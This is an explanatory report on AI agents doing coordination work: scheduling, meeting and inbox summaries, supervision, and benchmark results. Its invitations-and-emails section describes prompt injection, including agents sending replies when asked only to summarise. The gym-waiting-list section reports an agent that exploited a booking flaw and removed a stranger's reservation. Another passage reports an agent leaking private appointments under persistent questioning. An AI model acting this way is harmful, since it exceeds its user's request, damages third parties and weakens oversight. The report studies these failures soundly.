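# AI agents and coordination work in organisations: scheduling, summarising, reporting and the limits of human supervision

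## Coordination work in organisations and the agents now doing it

Coordination work fits other people's work together by arranging time, passing on information, tracking progress and resolving conflicts between tasks. Managers do much of it, and so do assistants, project leads and anyone who answers a colleague's email. Companies have begun to give parts of it to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that pursues a goal over several steps by using software tools such as email, calendars and databases. Some executives conclude that a company can run with far fewer managers, provided a few people remain to supervise the agents. That is possible only if the agents coordinate well enough and a few people can supervise a great deal of their work.

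### What coordination work consists of

In a department of 60 people preparing a product launch, engineers finish the product, marketing staff write the campaign, lawyers check the claims on the packaging, and a support team learns to answer customers' questions. In an ordinary week, the managers find an hour when people from all four groups can meet. They ask each team how far it has got and condense the answers into a page for their director. If the lawyers are late with the packaging text, somebody chases them because the printer is waiting. If two teams want the same designer on the same three days, somebody decides which team gets her.

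A person launching a product alone would do almost none of this. The work comes from dependencies between tasks, and *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994) defines coordination as "managing dependencies between activities". The survey draws on economics, computer science and organisation theory to match kinds of dependency with ways of managing them. Tasks that must happen at the same time need scheduling. When one task has to finish before another can start, people use notification, sequencing and tracking. A shared resource such as the designer can go to whoever asked first, to the task with the higher priority, to the team with the budget for her, or to whichever team a manager picks. Only the last method needs a manager each time, since the others can follow a rule once somebody has set it.

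Most of the managers' tasks in the launch mix a routine part with a part that takes judgement.

| Task in the launch | Routine part | Part that takes judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a meeting | Compare calendars, send invitations | Decide whether the meeting is worth everyone's hour, and whose other commitment gives way |
| Collect status | Ask each team, record the answers | Recognise when "nearly done" hides a problem |
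| Summarise for superiors | Condense the reports | Choose what the director needs to know |
| Chase a delay | Send reminders | Find out why the work is late and whether pressure will help |
| Settle a conflict | Apply an agreed order of priority | Decide when two priorities are equally urgent |

The routine part of coordination work is largely moving a fact from the person who has it to the person who needs it. This is harder when the person with the fact has a reason to slant it. Malone and Crowston observed that incentives, motivations and emotions matter far more in human systems than in computer systems, and that people with interdependent tasks may have conflicting interests. A team that fears for its budget may report good progress, and a manager who knows the team will discount the report.

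A manager's job also includes coaching and accountability, though neither is coordination work. Coaching helps a person get better at the job, and accountability means that a particular person answers for the result if the launch slips or the packaging makes a false claim. Kai-Fu Lee's *AI agents need middle managers too* argues that these duties stay with people, and that a manager has to bear the consequences of a contract even if an agent priced it. Lee, who runs the AI company 01.AI, also expects shorter chains of command. Some firms already divide the job along similar lines. The consultancy Deloitte describes how the Australian telecommunications company Telstra split the manager's role between "leaders of people", who are responsible for skills and careers, and "leaders of work", who are responsible for delivering projects on time and on budget.

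### How much working time it takes

The best available figures come from software logs. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms in an experiment between September 2023 and October 2024. Before anyone received a new tool, the average participant spent 11.7 hours a week reading and answering email and 5.2 hours in meetings on Teams, Microsoft's video-call and chat program. Recurring meetings took up 2.3 of those meeting hours. The logs count short gaps between emails as email time, and the researchers could not see what any message was about, so they could not tell a request for a status update from a negotiation with a customer. The participants were also heavy users of Microsoft's office programs, so they are a poor guide to workers such as nurses or shop staff.

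Some other widely quoted figures cover only part of the working day or a subset of workers. Microsoft's *Will AI Fix Work?* (2023) reported that the average employee spent 57% of their time communicating (23% in Teams meetings, 19% in chat and 15% in email). That is a share of active time in Microsoft's own applications, so it excludes time away from the screen. In a 2025 analysis of what it called the infinite workday, Microsoft reported that the average worker received 117 emails a day and 153 Teams messages per weekday. Microsoft also reported there that a meeting, email or notification interrupts employees every two minutes, but according to the analysis's notes on method, this figure covers only the fifth of users who receive the most messages.

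The evidence on managers is weaker because it is self-reported. According to a Deloitte survey of nearly 10,000 business and human-resources leaders in 93 countries, managers spend nearly 40% of their day on last-minute problems and administrative tasks, 15% on planning and 13% on developing their staff (Fortune, 2025). The 40% figure combines routine work, such as filling in forms, with problems that may take more judgement than anything else that week, such as a last-minute problem with a launch.

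Self-reported figures also depend on how the question is asked. Allwork.Space's *Managers Using AI Daily Report the Highest Coordination Burden, New Study Finds* (2026) covers a survey from In Parallel, a vendor of AI for such work. Managers guessed that coordination took about 21% of their week, but when they itemised their activities the total was 41%, nearly half of which was status meetings. In Parallel has an interest in the larger number, and itemised answers can count the same hour twice. The true figure for a manager in the launch department could be anywhere between the two.

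### Why organisations have layers

Span of control is the number of people who report directly to one manager. It is limited because a manager has limited attention, and each person's questions, delays and ambitions take time to follow. When the launch department had ten people, its head could know what each of them was doing. With 60 people, she cannot, so she appoints team managers, whose own work then has to be coordinated. If the company keeps growing, it adds a management layer, which is another level of managers between the people who do the work and the top.

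Lee describes an organisation as an information system in which no executive can read every document or speak to every employee, and each level of communication can degrade the message. A delay that an engineer calls serious may reach the director as a minor risk. Removing layers of management also causes problems. Lee recounts that Google tried this in the early 2000s, but its co-founder Larry Page was soon overwhelmed by expense reports and staff disputes, and the managers were back within a few months. Lee joined Google only in 2005, so this account is second-hand, but he says he himself relied on several layers of middle managers to build the company's business in China.

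A wider span can also do damage that takes longer to show. Deloitte reports a trial at a life sciences company that nearly tripled the number of field representatives under each manager. The managers coped with daily operations, but coaching suffered, engagement fell and resignations rose. Deloitte does not name the company or give figures for the losses, so the case illustrates the damage more than it measures it. It suggests that a company watching only its operations could judge a wide span a success for some time.

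### A prediction from 1958

The idea that machines could take over the information work of middle managers is almost as old as business computing. In 1958 Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler predicted in "Management in the 1980s", a *Harvard Business Review* article, that computers would thin out middle management within about a generation. The management writer Peter Drucker, in *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization*, recalled that other experts of the period went further and expected middle managers to vanish by 1980, with all decisions coming from the computer or from top executives using a "total information system". By his account, middle management instead went through a boom that lasted twenty years.

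Part of the reason was technical. The historian Thomas Haigh has shown that the "totally integrated" information systems in those early plans proved impossible to build, and that their promoters were publicly retreating by the end of the 1960s. Yet the forecast returned when personal computers arrived. *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers* (1993) cites a 1988 estimate that information technology had already eliminated about two million American middle-management jobs, almost a third of the total. It also cites a forecast by Drucker, who had mocked the first round of predictions, that more than 60% of middle managers would go in the following decade.

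Across the United States as a whole, however, management grew. Dawn's *Rise of the managers* (2016), reprinting a note from *Harvard Business Review*, reports that the number of managers, supervisors and their support staff rose by 90% between 1983 and 2014. The workforce also grew over those years, so managers' share of it is a fairer measure, and that rose too. *What's the Future of Middle Management?* (Gavett and Sawhney, 2025), republished by Inspiring Workplaces, reports that middle managers made up 9.2% of the American labour force in 1983 and 13% in 2022. Particular firms may still have made heavy cuts, because other employers' hiring would hide them in a national total.

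Computers did take over many of the tasks, which is why Lee calls the 1958 forecast "only half right". Letian Zhang's *The Changing Role of Managers* (2023) argues that tasks became more complex and management philosophy changed, so firms needed less direct supervision and much more collaboration. Employers' expectations of managers shifted accordingly in almost every sector, most of all in firms that concentrate on innovation. On that reading, easier access to information did not reduce the demand for coordination, because organisations took on work that needed more of it.

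The historical record is a reason for caution about the present forecast, but the forecast could still be right. Older systems could use only what people entered in fixed fields, while a language model can process the emails, meeting transcripts and support tickets that contain much of what a manager knows. The payments company Block plans to use this ability to replace managers' work of relaying information, and some companies have already given each manager more direct reports and removed layers of management.

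### What an AI agent does

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a program that supplies a goal, a list of tools and access to records. For example, a manager in the launch department might ask the agent to find the launch tasks that will miss their dates, get new dates from the people responsible, and send the manager a summary by Thursday noon.

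The agent begins by retrieving the project database and recent email threads about the launch, and finds that three tasks are late. The model then writes a plan to message two of the people responsible and skip the third, who gave a new date in an email yesterday. To send a message, the model makes a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text that names a tool, such as "send email", and specifies the recipient and the message. The surrounding program carries out the call and adds the outcome to the text the model works from. When the replies arrive, the agent checks them against the instruction. One colleague has answered "soon", which is not a date, so the agent writes to him again. It repeats these calls and checks until it can send the summary to the manager's inbox. The same model often makes the plan and checks the results, so a misreading at the start can go uncorrected.

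An assistant that only drafts text might summarise the email threads and propose a message to the lawyers, but the manager would still decide whom to ask, send the message and keep track of the answers. She can correct a bad draft before sending it, but when an agent writes a bad message, a colleague has already received it.

The experiment by Dillon and colleagues shows how much time workers can save with an AI tool that only drafts and summarises. The firms gave half of the participants Microsoft 365 Copilot, which at the time could summarise email threads, draft replies and write up meetings. Email time fell by 1.3 hours a week across everyone with access. It fell by 3.6 hours, or 31%, among people who became regular users because they were given access, with regular use defined as opening Copilot in at least half of the weeks. Time in meetings did not change, although people used Copilot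 most in Teams. The explanation that best fits the data is that workers can change how they handle email on their own, but need everyone's agreement to shorten a meeting. The typical participant had only one close colleague with the tool, so the result may not hold where a whole department has it.

Agents do at least some of the work that involves several people. Quartz quotes an employee of Asana, which sells project-tracking software, who used to spend four to five hours a week consolidating status updates. An agent now collects the updates, identifies what is blocking progress and drafts her talking points. This is a vendor's example of its own product, and it doesn't include how many blockers the agent missed.

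According to Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report*, the number of active agents in its office software grew fifteenfold in the year to March 2026, and eighteenfold in large enterprises. An agent counts as active if somebody used it on at least one day in a 28-day period, or if it completed at least one run on its own. The figure therefore measures how widely people are trying agents, but is a poor measure of how much work the agents do.

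### Three forms of supervision

Many tasks that organisations give to agents are workflows, which are recurring sequences of steps with a defined result, such as preparing the weekly status report. People can supervise a workflow in three ways, and most organisations will want a mix of them.

Under approval, a person must agree before the agent acts. The launch manager reads each message to the lawyers and either releases or changes it. This gives her the most control, but she has to spend time on every action, which limits how much time the agent can save her.

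Under monitoring, the agent acts without asking and a person can step in. For example, the agent moves meetings around the department's calendars while the manager reviews a log of the changes and reverses the ones she dislikes. Her review no longer delays the work, but a mistake takes effect before she sees it, and she has to notice it among many correct changes. Microsoft says a company can manage one bad output, but the risk compounds when bad outputs get through at scale.

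In exception handling, the person deals only with the cases that an agent cannot settle and passes on. If both teams claim the designer and the priority rules do not decide between them, the agent sends the question to the manager. This form takes the least of the manager's time, so it matters most to any plan for running a department with few managers. It also depends on the agent recognising which cases it cannot settle. If an agent misreads the printer's deadline and carries on, it reports no exception, and the manager may learn of the mistake only when the packaging fails to arrive.

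## How agents schedule meetings and allocate time

An agent can book a meeting that everyone attends and still have chosen a bad time, or have inconvenienced somebody else to get it. Scheduling can go wrong in these ways even though it looks like the easiest coordination work to give to an agent, because the calendars are already on a computer and anyone can check whether the meeting took place.

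### One request from start to finish

Suppose the marketing lead in the launch department writes to her agent: "Get me 45 minutes with engineering, support and the lawyer before the packaging goes to the printer." The agent first has to turn this sentence into constraints. The message gives the length but not the deadline, so the agent searches her email and finds that the printer wants the text by noon on Thursday. "The lawyer" could be any of three people, and the email threads show which of them is checking the packaging. If the agent picks the wrong lawyer, it will still book a valid meeting, but with the wrong person. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar sequence for a meeting that starts from an email thread: find the messages, work out who the participants are, check availability, create the event and follow up.

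Next the agent checks calendars. Inside a company it can usually see when colleagues are busy, but it has to ask outsiders and anyone who hides their calendar. If those people have agents too, the agents negotiate by message. *MASBench* (2026), a test of collaboration between agents, includes a procedure for keeping these negotiations short. A leading agent asks the others for the two or three broad blocks, such as Tuesday morning, when they have the most free time. Each block must contain an unbroken gap long enough for the meeting. The agents can then look for an exact time inside a block that suits everyone, without sending whole calendars.

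Booking can fail even after everyone agrees, for example if one agent enters 13:00 and another enters 14:00. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a meeting as booked only if all participants have it in the same slot and their earlier meetings still match.

### A feasible time and a good time

In the language of computer science, scheduling is constraint satisfaction with preferences. The constraints rule slots out: all four people must be able to attend, and the meeting must end before noon on Thursday. Preferences rank the slots that remain. Let *c* be the cost of a slot to one person, from 0 (no trouble) to 3 (serious disruption). The best slot is the feasible one with the lowest total:

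*C*(slot) = *c*(marketing lead) + *c*(engineer) + *c*(lawyer) + *c*(support lead)

| Slot | Marketing lead | Engineer | Lawyer | Support lead | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 10:00 | 0 | cannot attend | 0 | 1 | not feasible |
| Tuesday 15:00 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Wednesday 9:00 | cannot attend | 0 | 0 | 0 | not feasible |
| Wednesday 13:00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Wednesday 16:00 | 0 | 1 | cannot attend | 0 | not feasible |
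| Thursday 10:00 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

An agent that checks the week's slots in order and stops at the first feasible one books Tuesday at 15:00, which has a total penalty of 5. The best slot is Wednesday at 13:00, which has a penalty of 2.

A computer can easily add up how much a meeting time would inconvenience each attendee, but calendars record only some of that inconvenience. Suppose an agent is scheduling a meeting for an engineer, a lawyer, a marketing lead and a support lead. All four calendars are blank on Tuesday at 15:00, but the engineer keeps that afternoon for final tests and the lawyer will be on a train. On Wednesday at 13:00, the marketing lead has a lunch and the support lead has a weekly check-in, both easy to move. An agent that reads only the calendars finds no clashes on Tuesday and two on Wednesday, so it picks Tuesday, even though Wednesday would inconvenience the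 group less.

Researchers who test scheduling agents usually give them the facts they need. In one task from *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026), an agent plans a day of meetings in different places, and its instructions include the distances between them. The agents in *Terrarium* (2025) receive a ranking of the meetings by importance. Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, published in May 2026, provides the agent with its user's preference for each time slot, scored from 0 to 1. In an office, somebody would have to provide this information, or the agent would have to guess it from past behaviour. Good results on such tests therefore come from agents that start with information a real assistant takes months to learn.

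How much seniority should count is even harder to write down. The total above counts everyone's inconvenience equally. If the company counts the marketing lead's inconvenience four times because she is senior, Tuesday and Wednesday each total 5 and Thursday totals 4, so Thursday becomes the best slot even though it is the worst for the lawyer. Few companies would want to publish such weights, but a good human assistant knows them, and also knows whose closed door really means "do not disturb". Microsoft Research acknowledges that its scores treat everyone on the other side alike, and that pushing a senior executive too hard over a meeting time may damage a valuable relationship.

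When someone cancels, the agent has to reschedule with fewer options. Suppose it books a Wednesday meeting about packaging text that includes a lawyer and a marketing lead, and the lawyer pulls out late on Tuesday. The only slot left is Thursday at 10:00, when the lawyer has a client call that is difficult to move. The marketing lead has already rearranged her lunch for nothing, and the client now has to change plans for a meeting that doesn't involve him. In *CalBench*, an agent moving an earlier meeting must get all of its participants to move it too, including those who aren't in the new meeting.

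### Whose costs the agent counts

If the marketing lead's agent counts only her inconvenience, it will avoid Wednesday, which scores 1 for her, and choose Tuesday or Thursday, which score 0. Choosing Tuesday over Wednesday removes one point of inconvenience each for her and the support lead, but adds three for the engineer and two for the lawyer. She might have hesitated to ask that of two colleagues in person, but her agent makes the request, and she may never learn how much the slot inconvenienced them.

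Microsoft Research measured how well agents defend their own user in this kind of bargaining. An assistant managed one person's calendar for a day and received a meeting request from another agent. At least three slots were free on both calendars, and the researchers set the preferences as opposites, so that the best slot for one side was the worst for the other. The score is the share of the available value that the assistant won for its user:

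score = (value of the agreed slot − value of the worst slot) / (value of the best slot − value of the worst slot)

In tests by Microsoft Research, four models almost always booked a meeting but scored below 0.5 on average. An agent scores 0.5 if, for example, the user rates three slots 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and it accepts the middle one. In one run, GPT-4.1 accepted the first proposal without checking and double-booked its user. Telling the agents to consult every source and argue for the user helped, most of all for GPT-5.4, whose score rose by 0.21. Microsoft Research reports that Gemini 3 Flash combined a good outcome with a careful process in 90% of calendar tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the low averages unless the figures come from runs with different instructions.

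*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) uses the same score to reward small models during training, with zero for failing to agree. This makes sense for negotiating with a salesperson, but it is a poor goal inside a department, because each point an agent wins for its user may take more than a point from a colleague, and the company pays for both people's time. An employer that gives everybody a personal agent should at least decide whether those agents should minimise the total cost or put their own users' interests first.

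### Results with several private calendars

*CalBench* measures the total penalty for moving errands to fit in meetings, as well as each person's share of it. Five agents each hold a private calendar of 16 slots, most of them filled with errands, some of which cannot be moved. The agents must schedule five three-person meetings, one after another. They exchange messages about each meeting, then enter it in their own calendars independently. The penalty is the same for every errand in half of the 90 tasks and varies between errands in the rest.

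With equal costs, the seven models scheduled between 77% and 93% of their meetings, and Qwen 3.6 Plus did best. With differing costs, they scheduled between 77% and 84%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did best. The researchers designed every task so that all the meetings could fit. Each game mixed several models, so a model's score depends partly on the other models in its games.

An ordinary program without a language model scheduled every meeting, using fewer messages than any of the language models. Each participant's program sent the organiser a score for how inconvenient each slot was, and the organiser picked the slot with the lowest total. The comparison favours this program, because the language-model agents' instructions forbade them to share their scores in full. Another program, set to reveal as little as possible, scheduled fewer than half of the meetings. If colleagues are willing to share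 how inconvenient each slot is, a company therefore has little need for a language model to choose one. The model is more useful for understanding the request and finding out which slots are inconvenient, and by how much.

The most common weakness in booked meetings was avoidable disruption, and talking more did not reliably reduce it. GPT-5.4 Mini caused the most when the potential disruption varied. It proposed times about as often as the other models, but mentioned its own constraints or potential disruption far less (6.3% against 29.2%), so its partners could not take them into account. Zou and colleagues point out that saying less also kept its user's calendar more private, so protecting privacy can conflict with dividing the burden fairly.

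### Results on email and office tasks

*EmailBench* covers the work that surrounds booking a meeting, which includes finding messages, identifying people, and updating calendars, folders and task lists. Singh and colleagues at Microsoft ran eight model configurations on 206 tasks in a simulated mailbox. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed 33.5% of the tasks, although 99.7% of its tool calls ran without error. It passed 8 of the 9 folder tasks, but only 2 of the 12 that involved writing to a calendar and 1 of the 12 that involved reading one. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning passed 3 of the calendar-reading tasks and 1 of the calendar-writing tasks.

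The typical failure was a series of valid actions that did not fulfil the user's request. In one task, the agent had to sort unread mail into folders in a set order. It made 29 tool calls, created the same three folders a second time, and ran out of steps while announcing another search. In a different kind of failure, the GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 configurations each answered 71 of the 206 tasks without using any tool. Agents did worse on tasks that spanned more applications. Sonnet passed 37.7% of tasks confined to one area, such as messages, but 16.7% of those that spanned three.

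These scores probably understate what agents can do. Some tasks required tools that the researchers had not provided, and 30 specified a user whose mailbox was missing. After an agent moved a message, the mailbox could still show it in its old place, which may explain the duplicate folders. The simulated calendar also cut off fractions of an hour, a serious flaw in a test of scheduling. But removing the tasks with known access problems did not raise the scores, and Sonnet passed only 28.3% of the remaining 152. The researchers ran each configuration only once, and stronger models have since overtaken the newest one they tested, GPT-5.5.

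Agents in *CalBench* scheduled roughly four in five meetings, while the best configuration in *EmailBench* passed one in six calendar-writing tasks. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but *CalBench* gave its agents the participants, slots and costs in a tidy list. The gap suggests that agents fail more often at gathering the facts for a meeting than at agreeing on a time.

### What a calendar gives away

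A scheduling agent has to tell others when its user is busy, but seldom why. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested this distinction in 265 scenarios in which several employees share one system of agents. In one example, an employee is unavailable from 10:00 to 11:00 because of a medical appointment, and the agent should share the time but not the reason. Even leading models did not do this reliably, and they passed on private details more often when the details looked relevant to the task. Giving each employee a separate agent with separate data reduced the leaks, largely because the agents shared less of everything, including facts that the task required.

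Zou and colleagues, by contrast, found no case in which an agent revealed what a private entry was about. Their agents had explicit instructions not to share such details with people outside the meeting, and the other agents had no particular reason to ask about them. Persistent questioning can get an agent to reveal more. *Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025) includes a conversation in which a scheduling agent, while listing free times, mentions that its user has medical appointments and legal consultations.

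### Invitations and emails as instructions

An agent that arranges meetings has to read invitations and emails from other people, and their text reaches the model through the same channel as everything else it reads. The agent may therefore follow a stranger's instruction as if its user had written it, which security researchers call prompt injection. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) describes a "lethal trifecta" of conditions that make an agent risky: access to private data, the ability to communicate with the outside, and exposure to untrusted content. A scheduling agent normally meets all three, since it reads a private calendar, sends invitations and processes incoming mail.

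Many dangerous messages look like ordinary business, so filtering out suspicious commands will not solve the problem of prompt injection. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a refund and states that the department head has approved it. The agent should act on the claim if it is true, but often has no evidence that would expose a false one. Rules against trusting such claims therefore block real approvals if they are strict and let false ones through if they are lenient. Checking with the department head would settle the matter, but such checks take up managers' time.

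Agents can exceed their authority even when nobody is trying to trick them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave an email assistant a tool for sending messages but asked it only to summarise the user's mail. Llama 3.3, an older open model, sent a reply in about half of cases. A false claim of permission in the email raised the rate only from 49.8% to 54.0%, so most of the error came from ignoring the limits of the user's request. A version of the model with extra training against prompt injection sent replies more often, in 85% to 88% of cases. In a separate test of messages containing more than one request, permission for one carried over to another in up to 65% of cases. An agent allowed to confirm a meeting may therefore also grant other requests in the same email.

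### The gym waiting list

According to NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System*, a man in Australia identified as Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, was trying out an agent program called OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude as its model. He asked it to book a popular morning class at his gym. With no attacker involved, the agent found a weakness in the booking software and booked him in months further ahead than the gym allowed. ABC News reported the case on 10 August 2026, and the Australian Signals Directorate, which advises the public on cyber security, summarised the report the next day (ASD, 2026).

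Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for another class, and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* quotes the agent as replying that the booking software did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It said it had "tested" this by removing the person in first place, which moved Andrew up to third. He told it to put the person back, but it said it could not.

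The published evidence consists of Andrew's account and the messages he received. ASD repeats ABC's report and adds no findings, and the software company told ABC that it did not discuss specific security matters. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* notes that there are no reports of charges, that no Australian regulator or police force has publicly called the incident an attack, and that nobody has identified the person who lost the place. The article also says Andrew took first place on the list, which contradicts the agent's message. The accounts provide evidence for the removal of only one person from a waiting list.

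The agent acted much like the marketing lead's agent when it considers only the burden on her, except that the missing check also let it act on a stranger's booking directly. In many offices, assistants have permission to edit other people's calendars, so an agent that takes over their work could do the same without a software flaw. ASD advises people to give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to have a person review and approve their actions, particularly where other users may be affected. Most people would have considered booking a gym class low-risk, so the advice about which tasks to give agents would not have stopped Andrew. Requiring approval before the agent acted on anyone else's reservation would have prevented the problem, provided the software around the agent enforced that requirement.

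## How agents summarise meetings and messages

An agent that writes up a meeting determines what people who missed it will know about it. In the launch department, the director and most of the support team act on the summary and never play the recording. Those who attended also come to rely on the summary once they forget who promised what.

### From the recording to the task list

Suppose the marketing lead asks when the packaging text can go to the printer. The lawyer answers, "If I get the battery results by Tuesday, I can clear it on Wednesday." The engineer says the results should be ready by then, unless the test lab is full again. That afternoon, everyone on the project receives a summary with the line "Legal will clear the packaging text on Wednesday." The summary has turned the lawyer's conditional promise into a firm commitment by the legal department. The condition could have been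 lost at several points between the conversation and the final summary.

The agent works from a recording of the meeting, which contains only what the microphones pick up. If an engineer phones the lab afterwards, learns that it is full and tells a lawyer in the corridor, this will not be in the summary, which will be out of date before anybody reads it.

Speech-recognition software then turns the sound into text. If it writes "I get" instead of "if I get", the condition is lost before summarising begins. Such mistakes are usually measured by the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *AutoMeet* (2025), a trial of automatic summaries in automotive engineering, found a rate of 0.23 for a single presenter on a good recording and 0.65 for a mixture of presentation and group discussion. The language model that writes the summary can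 correct some of these mistakes, as *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) points out. It can guess that "battery resorts" should be "battery results", but if the software writes "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday", the sentence still makes sense and gives the model no sign of an error.

The software also has to work out who is speaking, by separating the voices and giving each one a name. If it attributes an engineer's remark to a lawyer, the lawyer may end up with the task of following up with a lab.

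Next the model selects what to keep. According to *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), this is harder for a meeting than for an article because important points are scattered across many speakers, a remark may depend on something said much earlier, and readers need different things. The paper's system extracts individual facts from the transcript, scores each for relevance from 1 to 10, keeps about 40% of them and writes the summary from those. The model is also instructed to discard filler such as "OK" and hedged statements such as "Maybe we should...". On two collections of meetings, the system reduced both invented content and omissions by about two points on a five-point scale, so the rules seem to work well overall. But a model that applied them strictly would drop the engineer's warning about the lab, which the marketing lead needs before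 she books the printer.

The model then compresses what remains. The condition takes up eight of the lawyer's fourteen words, so cutting it is the easiest way to shorten her sentence.

Many agents also extract a list of decisions and tasks, although people rarely announce either. *GADR* (da Silva and Gama, 2026) describes how decisions in software projects emerge from informal meetings, where they are implicit, fragmented and mixed with unrelated talk. A single request to a model works poorly on such material. In a small study of five real project meetings, a group of agents that checked and corrected their own drafts found most of the decisions that experts had identified. In the launch meeting, an agent filling in a form with fields for task, person and date would write "clear packaging text, lawyer, Wednesday" and leave out the condition, because the form has no field for one. The engineer's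 task of delivering the results by Tuesday might not appear at all, since nobody assigned it to her aloud.

Finally, the agent sends out the summary and may copy the tasks into the project plan. The marketing lead sees Wednesday in the plan and books the printer. The date can then pass from one management layer to the next without the lawyer's condition attached.

To produce a digest of an inbox, the agent follows a shorter version of the same procedure. It retrieves the new messages, groups them into threads, selects the ones that seem to matter, condenses them and lists the replies that the user owes. Each message comes with its sender's name, although the agent can still misattribute forwarded text. Suppose the printer writes that he can hold Thursday's slot if the deposit arrives by five o'clock. The digest omits the condition and reads "Printer has confirmed Thursday", so the marketing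 lead doesn't pay the deposit. She could check the full email, but she asked for a digest so that she wouldn't have to open every email.

### Four kinds of error

A summary of the launch meeting could contain any of the following errors.

| Error | What the summary contains | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | "The lab has reserved Monday for the tests." | A search of the transcript, or a call to the lab |
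| Wrong attribution | "The lawyer will get the results from the lab." | The recording, or an objection from the lawyer |
| False certainty | "Legal will clear the text on Wednesday." | The lawyer's exact words |
| Omission | Nothing about the results due on Tuesday | A comparison with the whole meeting |

False certainty is easy to overlook because most of the sentence is true. The lawyer did talk about clearing the text on Wednesday. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) identifies a related error, in which a summary presents a speaker's claim as an established fact. For example, "The engineer expects the results by Tuesday" becomes "The results will be ready by Tuesday", and the reader can't tell that the date was one person's estimate.

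*Is my Meeting Summary Good?* (Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp, 2024) defines a total omission as leaving out a relevant topic, and a partial omission as mentioning the topic without capturing it in detail. The lawyer's missing condition is a partial omission that also creates false certainty, so one cut can produce two of the errors in the table.

Omissions are the hardest errors to notice in a summary. An invented or misattributed sentence is on the page, so a lawyer can see her name next to a task she never accepted. To find an omission, she would have to compare the summary with the original meeting, which is the work the summary was meant to save her. An omission is therefore often a silent error, meaning a mistake that produces no warning and leaves the result looking normal.

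Automatic checking has the same weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested language models as checkers of AI-written medical notes and found that they can verify what a note contains but tend to miss omissions. They did better when given a list of facts and told to check the note for each one separately. A company could adapt this by having the checker go through every promise in the transcript and check whether the summary includes the person, the date and any condition. The checker would still miss anything lost in recording or transcription.

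### Measured error rates

The most detailed recent test of meeting notes comes from Otter.ai, which sells note-taking software. In *OSynth*, Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) tested two systems, one built from OpenAI's models and one from Google's Gemini models, on 238 meetings at 15 fictional organisations. A language model wrote the scripts and speech software read them aloud, so the researchers knew exactly who had promised what. Each system wrote up every meeting from the audio alone, then with its own notes on earlier meetings, and then with the organisation's slides, emails, lists of names and samples of each person's voice as well.

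| Measure | OpenAI, audio only | OpenAI, with organisation's material | Gemini, audio only | Gemini, with organisation's material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word errors per 100 words | 16.2 | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Numbers and dates recovered | 68.0% | 88.3% | 96.0% | 97.5% |
| Technical terms recovered | 68.4% | 77.8% | 80.9% | 84.1% |
| Tasks assigned to the right person | 48.5% | 69.0% | 6.9% | 63.0% |
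| Same speaker given the same name across meetings | 22.0% | 47.6% | 26.5% | 34.9% |

Even with all the available material, both systems failed to name the right person for roughly a third of the tasks they listed. Gemini scored very low from audio alone partly because a system without a list of participants has to guess names from what people call one another. Gemini also had to give the exact name, while the OpenAI system received credit for partial matches, so the scores for assigning tasks do not show which system is better. In one meeting, the OpenAI system assigned Devon Ashby's task to "Bevan", then to "Devin" once it had the earlier notes, and found the right name only when it had the organisation's material.

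The results also show that a transcript with a low word error rate can still get important details wrong, because a misheard "um" counts as much as a misheard deadline. The extra material reduced the OpenAI system's word errors by less than two per 100 words, but it raised the share of numbers and dates recovered by 20 percentage points. From audio alone, the system had written "PAX eight" for "pacs.008", the identifier of a type of payment message.

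Porada and colleagues do not claim that their figures would apply to recordings of real meetings. The scripts were fairly realistic, and people asked to pick the artificial excerpt from a pair were right 56.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The audio was less realistic, because the voices sounded as if they were reading aloud. On eight real meetings, the faithfulness of the Gemini system's summaries rose slightly, from 3.50 to 3.63 out of 5, when it had its notes from earlier meetings. The comparison between the columns is therefore more useful than any single number, and it suggests that a company should give its agent at least a list of participants.

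Medicine has better evidence on products that people already use, because doctors in several countries let AI scribes listen to consultations and draft the notes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and examined the resulting 565 notes. The consultations included British recordings with actors as patients, American consultations, and 40 that the researchers wrote. AI models searched every note for possible errors, and a second panel of models tried to refute each one. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. A doctor among the researchers upheld 20 of 21 surviving errors in a blind check, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample.

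Several of these errors resemble what happened to the lawyer's promise. One scribe recorded a heart test as performed when the surgery had not yet arranged it. In another case, a clinician suggested one splint and immediately replaced it with a different one, but two scribes recorded the first as applied. Two scribes wrote up telephone consultations as if the doctor had physically examined the patient. One repeatedly omitted the doctor's stated diagnosis, leaving treatment advice without a reason. The scribes had no access to patient records, which probably increased the number of invented names and dates. Without those two kinds of error, the rate falls to 24.8%.

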